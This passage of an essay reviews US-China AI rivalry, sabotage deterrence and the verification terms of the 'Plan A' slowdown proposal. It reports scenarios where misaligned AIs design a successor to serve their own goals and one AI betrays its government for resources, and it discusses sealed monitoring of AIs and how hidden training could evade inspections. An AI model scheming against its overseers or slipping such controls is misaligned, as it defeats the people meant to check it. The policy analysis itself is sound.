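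Seeing the progress may be the hardest part. The paper says a spy at most AI companies needs only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service. Spying might reveal what a company is training, but a government also has to judge when the project becomes intolerable. Spies' reports also go out of date quickly in a fast takeoff. If OpenBrain does research at 25 times the ordinary pace, a report that takes a month to reach Beijing is 25 months of ordinary research behind. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) adds that AGI might not arrive at a single, observable moment, which would leave a rival with no clear signal to act.

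The paper argues more convincingly that datacentres are easy to hit. No current defence can protect an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. But a strike on a datacentre does not destroy the model if its owner keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere and has other chips to run it on.

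In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, contributors debate these dangers. One of them, Karl Mueller, argues that making American AI vulnerable enough to reassure China would be physically and politically difficult, because it is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies. He says a few small strikes would not cripple it, and large ones would risk a nuclear response.

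Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep sabotage from turning into war by agreeing in advance on what each action means, building large datacentres far from cities, and distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. The threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually inspect a site and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing its secrets.

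### The main criticisms of MAIM

*Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM becomes dangerously unstable if AI projects can withstand hacking and sabotage. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike, and firing missiles at a nuclear power's datacentre could start a nuclear war. This problem arises in *AI 2027* when American cyberattacks fail and the Pentagon starts planning strikes.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want states to improve their cyberattacks so that missiles are unnecessary, and to agree not to fortify their datacentres. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. If a state fortified its datacentres anyway, its rivals could threaten something else it valued.

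Many of the measures that keep out thieves also keep out saboteurs. A company that disconnects its servers and vets its staff protects its model weights from spies, but it also makes its training runs harder to disrupt. To reassure China, the United States would have to leave its projects open to Chinese sabotage but not to Chinese theft, and nobody has shown how to do that. Mueller argues more generally that a country cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

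Training runs vary even when nobody interferes with them, so a victim of covert sabotage may blame bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it limits the diplomatic damage. But a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, so unnoticed sabotage might delay superintelligence without persuading a government to stop trying.

Sabotage of nuclear programmes has a mixed record. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the world may end up with mutual threats of sabotage by default, and cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. Germany never built a bomb, but North Korea did. None of the three could have retaliated with an arsenal like China's or America's, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a government would risk sabotaging a major nuclear power.

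If MAIM worked, each side would slow the other's AI development, as *Against racing to AGI* points out. That would be a great advantage over a race. The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues is more convincing as a warning that an open bid for dominance invites attack than as a plan for stability. Stability would depend on a government judging a rival's secret progress correctly and in time, again and again.

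### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A country that can still destroy its rival's cities has much less to fear from falling behind. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to take this ability away. A state with nuclear weapons can hit another country's population without first defeating its army, so the weapons protect even weak states. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

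To end the protection that nuclear weapons provide, an attacker would need to destroy almost every warhead in a first strike or stop almost every one the enemy launched. Suppose the defender has 100 warheads (China has several times as many) and AI gives the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even at 99.9% each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives.

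The outcomes would not be independent if AI could disable the command system that all the weapons depend on. Fearon replies that states can disconnect these systems more thoroughly, and that such an attack would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A defender could also use decoys or nuclear bombs smuggled into the attacker's country in advance. Russia is already developing a nuclear torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

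In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) are less sure that deterrence will hold. Submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold, so that by 2040 the field would have made a century of ordinary progress. The United States plans to build twelve new nuclear missile submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of its service life.

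This illustrates what might go wrong and is not a forecast, and a tenfold speed-up in research does not mean that navies could build the sensors ten times as fast. Fearon also passes on a colleague's suggestion that countries could move their submarines to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. His case is strong for a country that has years to respond, but weaker in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, where a government might have only months to change how it protects its weapons.

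Nuclear weapons also protect some interests better than others. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. China would accept a very high risk to save its government, so a large American lead in AI would probably not force it to surrender. A crisis over Taiwan would be more dangerous because each country might think the other cares less.

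AI could matter more in a conventional war over Taiwan. American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable them early in an invasion. Overall, he expects AI to favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under machine surveillance. He also thinks fear of hacking could make leaders less willing to start complicated operations, since neither side would know which of its systems would work.

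### Whether states would strike

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the side that falls behind might attack. If a government believed its rival was about to get AI that could neutralise its nuclear weapons, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even with incomplete information. During the Cold War, governments had decades to develop theories of deterrence, hotlines and regular contact between their armed forces, but with AI the balance might change within weeks or months.

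Mueller doubts that fear alone would lead a state to attack. Its leaders must also conclude that attacking is a good idea, and leaders usually avoid wars that they expect would do their country great harm. He does not rule out an attack out of desperation, and compares Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat to Japan's leaders in 1941. But China might also be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it could and put the technology to use faster. In that case, attacking American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to copy. *AI 2027* lists war, a deal or surrender, but leaves out the possibility that China would wait and copy.

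Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. If Chinese leaders wrongly think that American AI is about to make their missiles useless, they have the same reason to attack as if it were true. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AGI. Washington will find this advice hard to follow because AI companies and their investors benefit from dramatic claims and have much more influence than the government on opinion about AGI.

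Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that fast progress could be safer than slow progress if rivals can observe it. Seeing a rival's progress clearly would help a government that overestimates it, but could provoke the attack Kreps wants to prevent if the rival really is about to win.

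Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations about timing. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps assumes it is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He was too optimistic in expecting AI to become superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics in 2025, but progress in 2026 has been much closer to his forecast than to Kreps's. The record of Cold War deterrence is less reassuring if governments have less time to adapt.

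CNAS thinks that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. Even so, it advises Washington to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first, and to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building it. So even while the United States leads, its planners would be tempted to strike first if they thought China was about to overtake them.

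None of the senior national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident that they could predict the outcome either. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, said that officials hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

Analysts agree more about the form an attack would take. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, and Mueller considers a major war the easiest attack to deter because everyone can foresee the consequences. Small, deniable sabotage is harder to prevent because the victim may not know whom to punish. It can still lead to a larger war if the victim identifies the attacker or blames the wrong country.

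Exercises could narrow the disagreement about when leaders would go further. Tabletop exercises like those behind *AI 2027* are better at showing which moves players think of than how often governments would make them. A more informative exercise would give every team the same lead or deficit and vary only their beliefs about AGI. Organisers would tell some teams that the winner could disarm its rival, and others that nuclear deterrence would survive. If only the first group attacked, that would suggest that beliefs about AGI influence the decision to go to war more than the lead itself does.

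## How an agreement between the United States and China would work

Governments that fear each other's AI can negotiate instead of fighting, but each then needs a way to check whether the other is keeping its promises. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China never find one they trust. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is largely about how they could find one.

### Deals in *AI 2027*

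In the slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a joint slowdown in December 2027, but neither government trusts the proposed checks enough to stop. The talks also start very late. Inspectors would need time to find the other side's chips, and engineers would need months to build monitoring equipment, while OpenBrain does 20 months of ordinary research every month.

In the race ending, the two countries sign a treaty after an arms build-up brings them close to war. They agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1, and to install new chips that run only Consensus-1 and reveal any tampering. But the two existing AIs are misaligned, and they have designed Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between their own goals. The chips keep each AI from cheating the other but don't protect humans from either.

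The slowdown ending also includes a treaty, in mid-2028. By then the American AI is aligned, but DeepCent's is not. DeepCent's AI bargains for itself, and its position is weak because it has less compute. It settles for some of the resources of outer space in exchange for betraying the Chinese government.

By the time the two governments sign these treaties, they already depend on AI to negotiate the terms and design the checks. A country whose AI is misaligned has no independent way to judge what it is signing. This is a strong reason to negotiate earlier, while people can still understand the checks.

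### Why the two countries sign in Plan A

In Plan A, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the presidential election a year later. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the candidates choose among five policies:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can |
| C | Gives up a few months of its lead to work on safety |
| B | Also slows China down, with export controls, cyberattacks or military strikes |
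| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each can verify |
| S | Agrees with China to shut frontier AI development down |

The new president chooses Plan A in 2029. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains that the scenario assumes wise American leaders, while every other government acts in its own interest. China signs because it also fears losing control of AI, and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. A lead would not protect the United States from its own AI, or from an American company or president who used that AI to take power. Other countries get datacentres, access to the models and a share of the new wealth.

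According to the passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the leading AI companies will object to the plan and find reasons why some other policy, under which they keep gaining power, is best for humanity.

Kokotajlo now regrets that the story includes so little domestic regulation before the deal. He thinks China would be more likely to agree to rules that the United States had already imposed on itself. Chinese developers also build on American research, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese developers too.

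According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, the plan's writers see a 5 to 20% chance that something like it will happen. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### The terms

At the start of the agreement, each country declares its chips, and companies pause training new models but keep serving customers with existing ones. The two governments also take joint control of the supply of new chips. Few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors at those companies can check that every chip goes to a licensed datacentre.

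After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". Companies publish their algorithms, their training methods and a record of what runs in their research datacentres. Inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Switzerland and Singapore check that the record is complete. Separate datacentres serve customers, whose conversations stay private.

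Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* that companies should publish "everything but the model weights". If the weights were public, anyone could remove the safeguards, and a secret project could use a strong model to do its research. In the plan's forecast of an unrestricted race, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI that outperforms top experts.

Publishing the research lets outside scientists look for dangerous methods and for signs that a company is giving its AI a hidden loyalty. It also helps other companies and countries catch up, so a discovery no longer gives its owner much of a lead. This weakens the motive to race, but publishing also gives China the United States' most valuable secrets.

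Each government regulates its own companies, without a world regulator. Other governments can see what those companies do and complain. Kokotajlo compares this to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when staff from the two hostile countries stayed in constant contact while spying on each other.

The essay *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. The plan explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's computing, but hardly says who decides when they disagree about what they see. A member of the Plan A team replied that transparency and case-by-case bargaining would still be much better than the present situation, and invited better proposals. That is a fair defence of the plan as a starting point, but governments would have to decide every few months how capable to let AI become, and if they cannot agree,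 the deal could collapse even though nobody has cheated.

### The path to 2040

Both governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. They try to improve AI mostly by adding compute, because inspectors can count chips but cannot stop an algorithm from spreading. AI improves quickly in the early 2030s, until it is about as good as the best human experts in every field. The governments then pause for several years.

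Even with the pause, the American economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments later limit growth to one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. The government pays every citizen a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices.

During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment. People do not have to trust them fully, because the AIs run in sealed datacentres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also deliberately build some misaligned models to test whether they could escape.

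Around 2040, if researchers are confident that they have aligned the AIs, governments give the AIs control over a few critical decisions, such as whether nuclear weapons may be launched. Elected and party leaders continue to run ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after in the story, but Alexander says it could be delayed until 2100 if the AIs needed that long to make it safe.

A complete shutdown would seem safer, and the plan expresses some sympathy for it. The plan's main objection is that treaties do not last. The START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. If an AI treaty collapsed after ten years without progress on alignment, the race would resume with better chips, and secret projects would have had ten years to work.

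In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. Soares would prefer a shutdown, but hopes that Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to order one. Which is better depends on whether a treaty would fail before researchers convinced themselves of wrong answers, and there is little evidence about either.

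### Intelligence and inspections

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect secret datacentres or forbidden training runs. Five need little or no help from the suspected country: satellites and other remote sensing, monitoring of energy use, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The other five are inspections of datacentres, of chip factories and of AI developers, chips that report their location, and chips that report their use.

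Each country can immediately use its intelligence agencies to check the other's compliance, without having to trust the other. This works well for large sites, because a datacentre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But satellite images don't show whether a datacentre is training a model or answering customers' questions, and small sites look like ordinary buildings.

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, using sales records to find those outside the largest datacentres. This estimate may be optimistic because records of smuggled chips are often false, as the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures shows. Inspectors at chip factories would help more with preventing future smuggling than with finding chips that have already disappeared.

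### Switched-off chips

A promise to keep a datacentre switched off is the easiest to check. A datacentre that is off uses almost no power and gives off almost no heat, and an inspector can confirm this without learning any company secrets. Governments could therefore use a shutdown as an emergency measure while they negotiate a better agreement.

Shutting down AI chips is also the most disruptive promise to keep, because hospitals, banks and armies would lose the AI services running on them. An owner who broke the agreement could switch the chips back on within hours, unless inspectors had removed or disabled them. The shutdown also wouldn't affect chips that nobody had declared.

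Governments can avoid most of the drawbacks of an agreement by banning training but allowing companies to keep running existing models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose such an agreement, led by the United States and China. It would halt dangerous advances and preserve access to current, safe applications. Inspectors would have to determine whether chips are being used to train new models or to run existing ones.

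### Monitoring hardware

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge updates, while answering a question sends out only a little text. Inspectors could therefore hinder secret training by limiting how fast groups of servers can send data to each other. If each group could send 10 megabytes per second and a full model update took up one terabyte, sending one update would take about 28 hours. Normal training exchanges updates every few seconds. A country that cheated could compress the updates and send them less often. Compressing them a hundredfold would cut the delay to about 17 minutes, so the limit would slow secret training but might not stop it.

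*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a more thorough check. A device on the network cable records the traffic in and out of the servers. The operator hands over a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone altered it. Inspectors later choose parts of the record at random, and an isolated computer repeats the calculations behind them to test whether the results match.

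Inspectors catch large violations by repeating only a small, random share of calculations. If they repeat one in every thousand, an operator who falsifies a thousand calculations has a 37% chance of escaping detection. The chance falls below 1% for five thousand falsified calculations, and secretly training a frontier model would require far more.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new datacentre. American companies already spend far more than that on datacentres. Time is a bigger constraint than money. Alexander expects the equipment to take one or two years to develop, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking datacentres is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. That would be too late for a treaty negotiated during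 a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*.

The inspectors' computer that repeats the calculations may reveal trade secrets or private conversations. Plan A avoids much of this problem because companies publish their algorithms. Under a less open treaty, a government would have to trust that the computer was not leaking anything. Cryptographic proofs can in principle show that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents, but they still take far more computing than the calculation itself.

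Some training also looks like ordinary use. Developers now improve models by having them attempt millions of tasks and learn from the successes. A country could generate these attempts in a monitored datacentre, then train the model on the successful ones in a much smaller hidden cluster. Inspectors would need to check why the model was given those tasks, as well as whether its answers were genuine.

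### AI lie detection

A more speculative option is to use AI to find out whether officials, or the AIs that work for them, are lying about a secret project. This could help detect violations that leave little physical evidence.

Suppose inspectors question 2,000 Chinese officials and engineers, five of whom know about a hidden datacentre. Their lie detector catches 90% of liars and wrongly accuses 5% of honest people. It would almost certainly flag at least one of the five, along with about 100 honest people. Inspectors could use these results to decide where to look, but not to prove that China had cheated.

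People who know nothing about the project can deny it honestly, so a government would try to keep those who know away from the inspectors. Each country would also distrust a lie detector built by the other. An AI's answers would be hard to trust too, because researchers cannot yet reliably tell whether a capable model is deceiving them. Lie detection could support inspections, but a treaty that depended on it would be very fragile.

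### What a hidden cluster could achieve

No combination of these methods will find every chip, so governments have to decide how much hidden compute they can tolerate. Suppose the leading open project could reach superintelligence in one year at full speed, and a rival hides a cluster with 5% as much compute. If research speed is proportional to compute, the hidden cluster would need 20 years.

Proportionality is probably too reassuring, because researchers with fewer chips can concentrate on their best experiments. Kokotajlo guesses that a tenth of the compute would make research only about three times slower. The AI Futures Project has also used a factor of about five, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The choice makes a large difference:

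| Slowdown from having a tenth of the compute | Hidden cluster with 5% of the leader's compute | Hidden cluster with 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (proportional) | 20 years | 67 years |
| 5 times | 8 years | 19 years |
| 3 times | 4 years | 7 years |

The AI Futures Project estimates that a project using the missing 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade. But if the leading company has 20% of the world's compute, a hidden cluster with 1.5% would have 7.5% as much compute as the leader, and would need only three to six years at the two lower rates. The estimate of more than a decade is more likely to hold if a cheater can gather only some of the missing chips in one project.

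A hidden cluster also matters less if open research continues. With speeds measured as fractions of full speed:

time to catch up = lead / (hidden speed − open speed)

Suppose an open project is six months of full-speed research ahead of a hidden one and then stops completely. A hidden project running at 5% of full speed catches up in ten years, and one running at 24% catches up in about two. If the agreement instead lets open research continue at 10% of full speed, the slower hidden project never catches up, and the faster one needs about three and a half years. This is one of the best arguments for slowing research rather than stopping it completely.

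Long projects are also harder to keep secret. If spies have a 20% chance of discovering a hidden cluster each year, it has a 41% chance of lasting four years undetected but only about a 1% chance of lasting twenty.

Hidden clusters are therefore tolerable if they are small, if open research stays ahead of them, and if the agreement reaches its goal before the projects using them can finish. Better algorithms could undermine all three conditions, because a secret project can use everything the open projects publish while keeping its own discoveries to itself. Alexander concedes that counting chips will no longer work once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware.

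### If the agreement breaks down

Plan A holds back research but lets compute keep growing. Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new datacentres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. Each side can also trigger kill switches in the other's datacentres. If the agreement collapses, both lose their new chips and return roughly to where they started. Kokotajlo says that without such a system, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's datacentres and start a world war.

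Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Cheating might succeed within days, so the other government would have to detect the violation and respond almost at once. Responding would also destroy its own economy, since the cheating country would retaliate and both countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence could therefore stop a government from punishing a violation.

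As one remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy, and the two countries would have given an AI the kind of power the agreement was meant to keep from it.

As an alternative, Forethought suggests limiting chips and chip factories first and letting algorithms improve slowly. This could produce AI that is harder to understand, and algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. But governments could add chips later if this approach went badly, whereas destroying chips they had already built would be very hard. Limiting chips first is therefore the better starting point until somebody has shown that the destruction threat would work.

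### Objections to the bargain itself

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that many of the terms that make the deal attractive to Beijing would make it unacceptable in Washington. The deal gives China American algorithms and time to catch up, but if the United States kept a decisive advantage instead, China would see the agreement as containment. Better monitoring cannot settle this dispute, because it is about who should have power.

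In Forethought's figures, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040, the United States has 35%, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the new chips, China would be in a much stronger position than before the deal. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination.

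Defenders of the deal can reply that the American lead is worth less than it seems if it lasts only a few months and ends in a superintelligence that nobody controls. This argument will not persuade an official who expects to control it. The same disagreement over control determines whether the race models produce a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

Another objection is that delay would sacrifice some of the benefits of advanced AI, which Scher and colleagues accept is true of their proposal. Alexander answers that even Plan A's slow path could bring a cure for cancer by 2035. This depends on very optimistic economic forecasts, but the plan doesn't depend on them, because if expert-level AI turned out to be less useful than expected, a pause at that level would also sacrifice less.

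The objection is stronger if superintelligence is not coming soon. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the whole scenario implausible. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who expects no superintelligence should oppose the plan, since governments would then be monitoring the world's computers and giving away commercial secrets to prevent something that was not going to happen. Governments could reduce this risk by developing the monitoring equipment now and postponing the burdensome restrictions until AI is more capable.

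### What the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House published a list of outcomes on the 25th. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November. They also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pursued in talks before the summit.

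The dialogue may cover ordinary AI products despite its name, because the two sides agreed to use Trump's term for AI in general. Berkowitz reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A channel could still be useful if, for example, an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, because the Chinese government might otherwise assume that the US government had ordered the attack.

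In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no inspections and did not cover conventional weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices would be much harder to check than rules for datacentres, because armed forces will not let a rival examine their equipment.

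Wider international rules remain a proposal. China suggested a global organisation for cooperation on AI in July 2025. Two months later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. That position does not rule out Plan A, which starts with two governments and has no world regulator. But Trump has said that beating China matters most in AI, and Plan A would require him or his successor to help China catch up.

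The dialogue could prepare for a later agreement without settling that question. The two governments could define a serious incident, test monitoring equipment in one datacentre in each country, and compare estimates of how many chips each has. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, use and rough location of compute among the things inspectors can check now or soon. A trial would cost little and reveal few secrets. It would also save one or two years if leaders later decided they needed a deal quickly.
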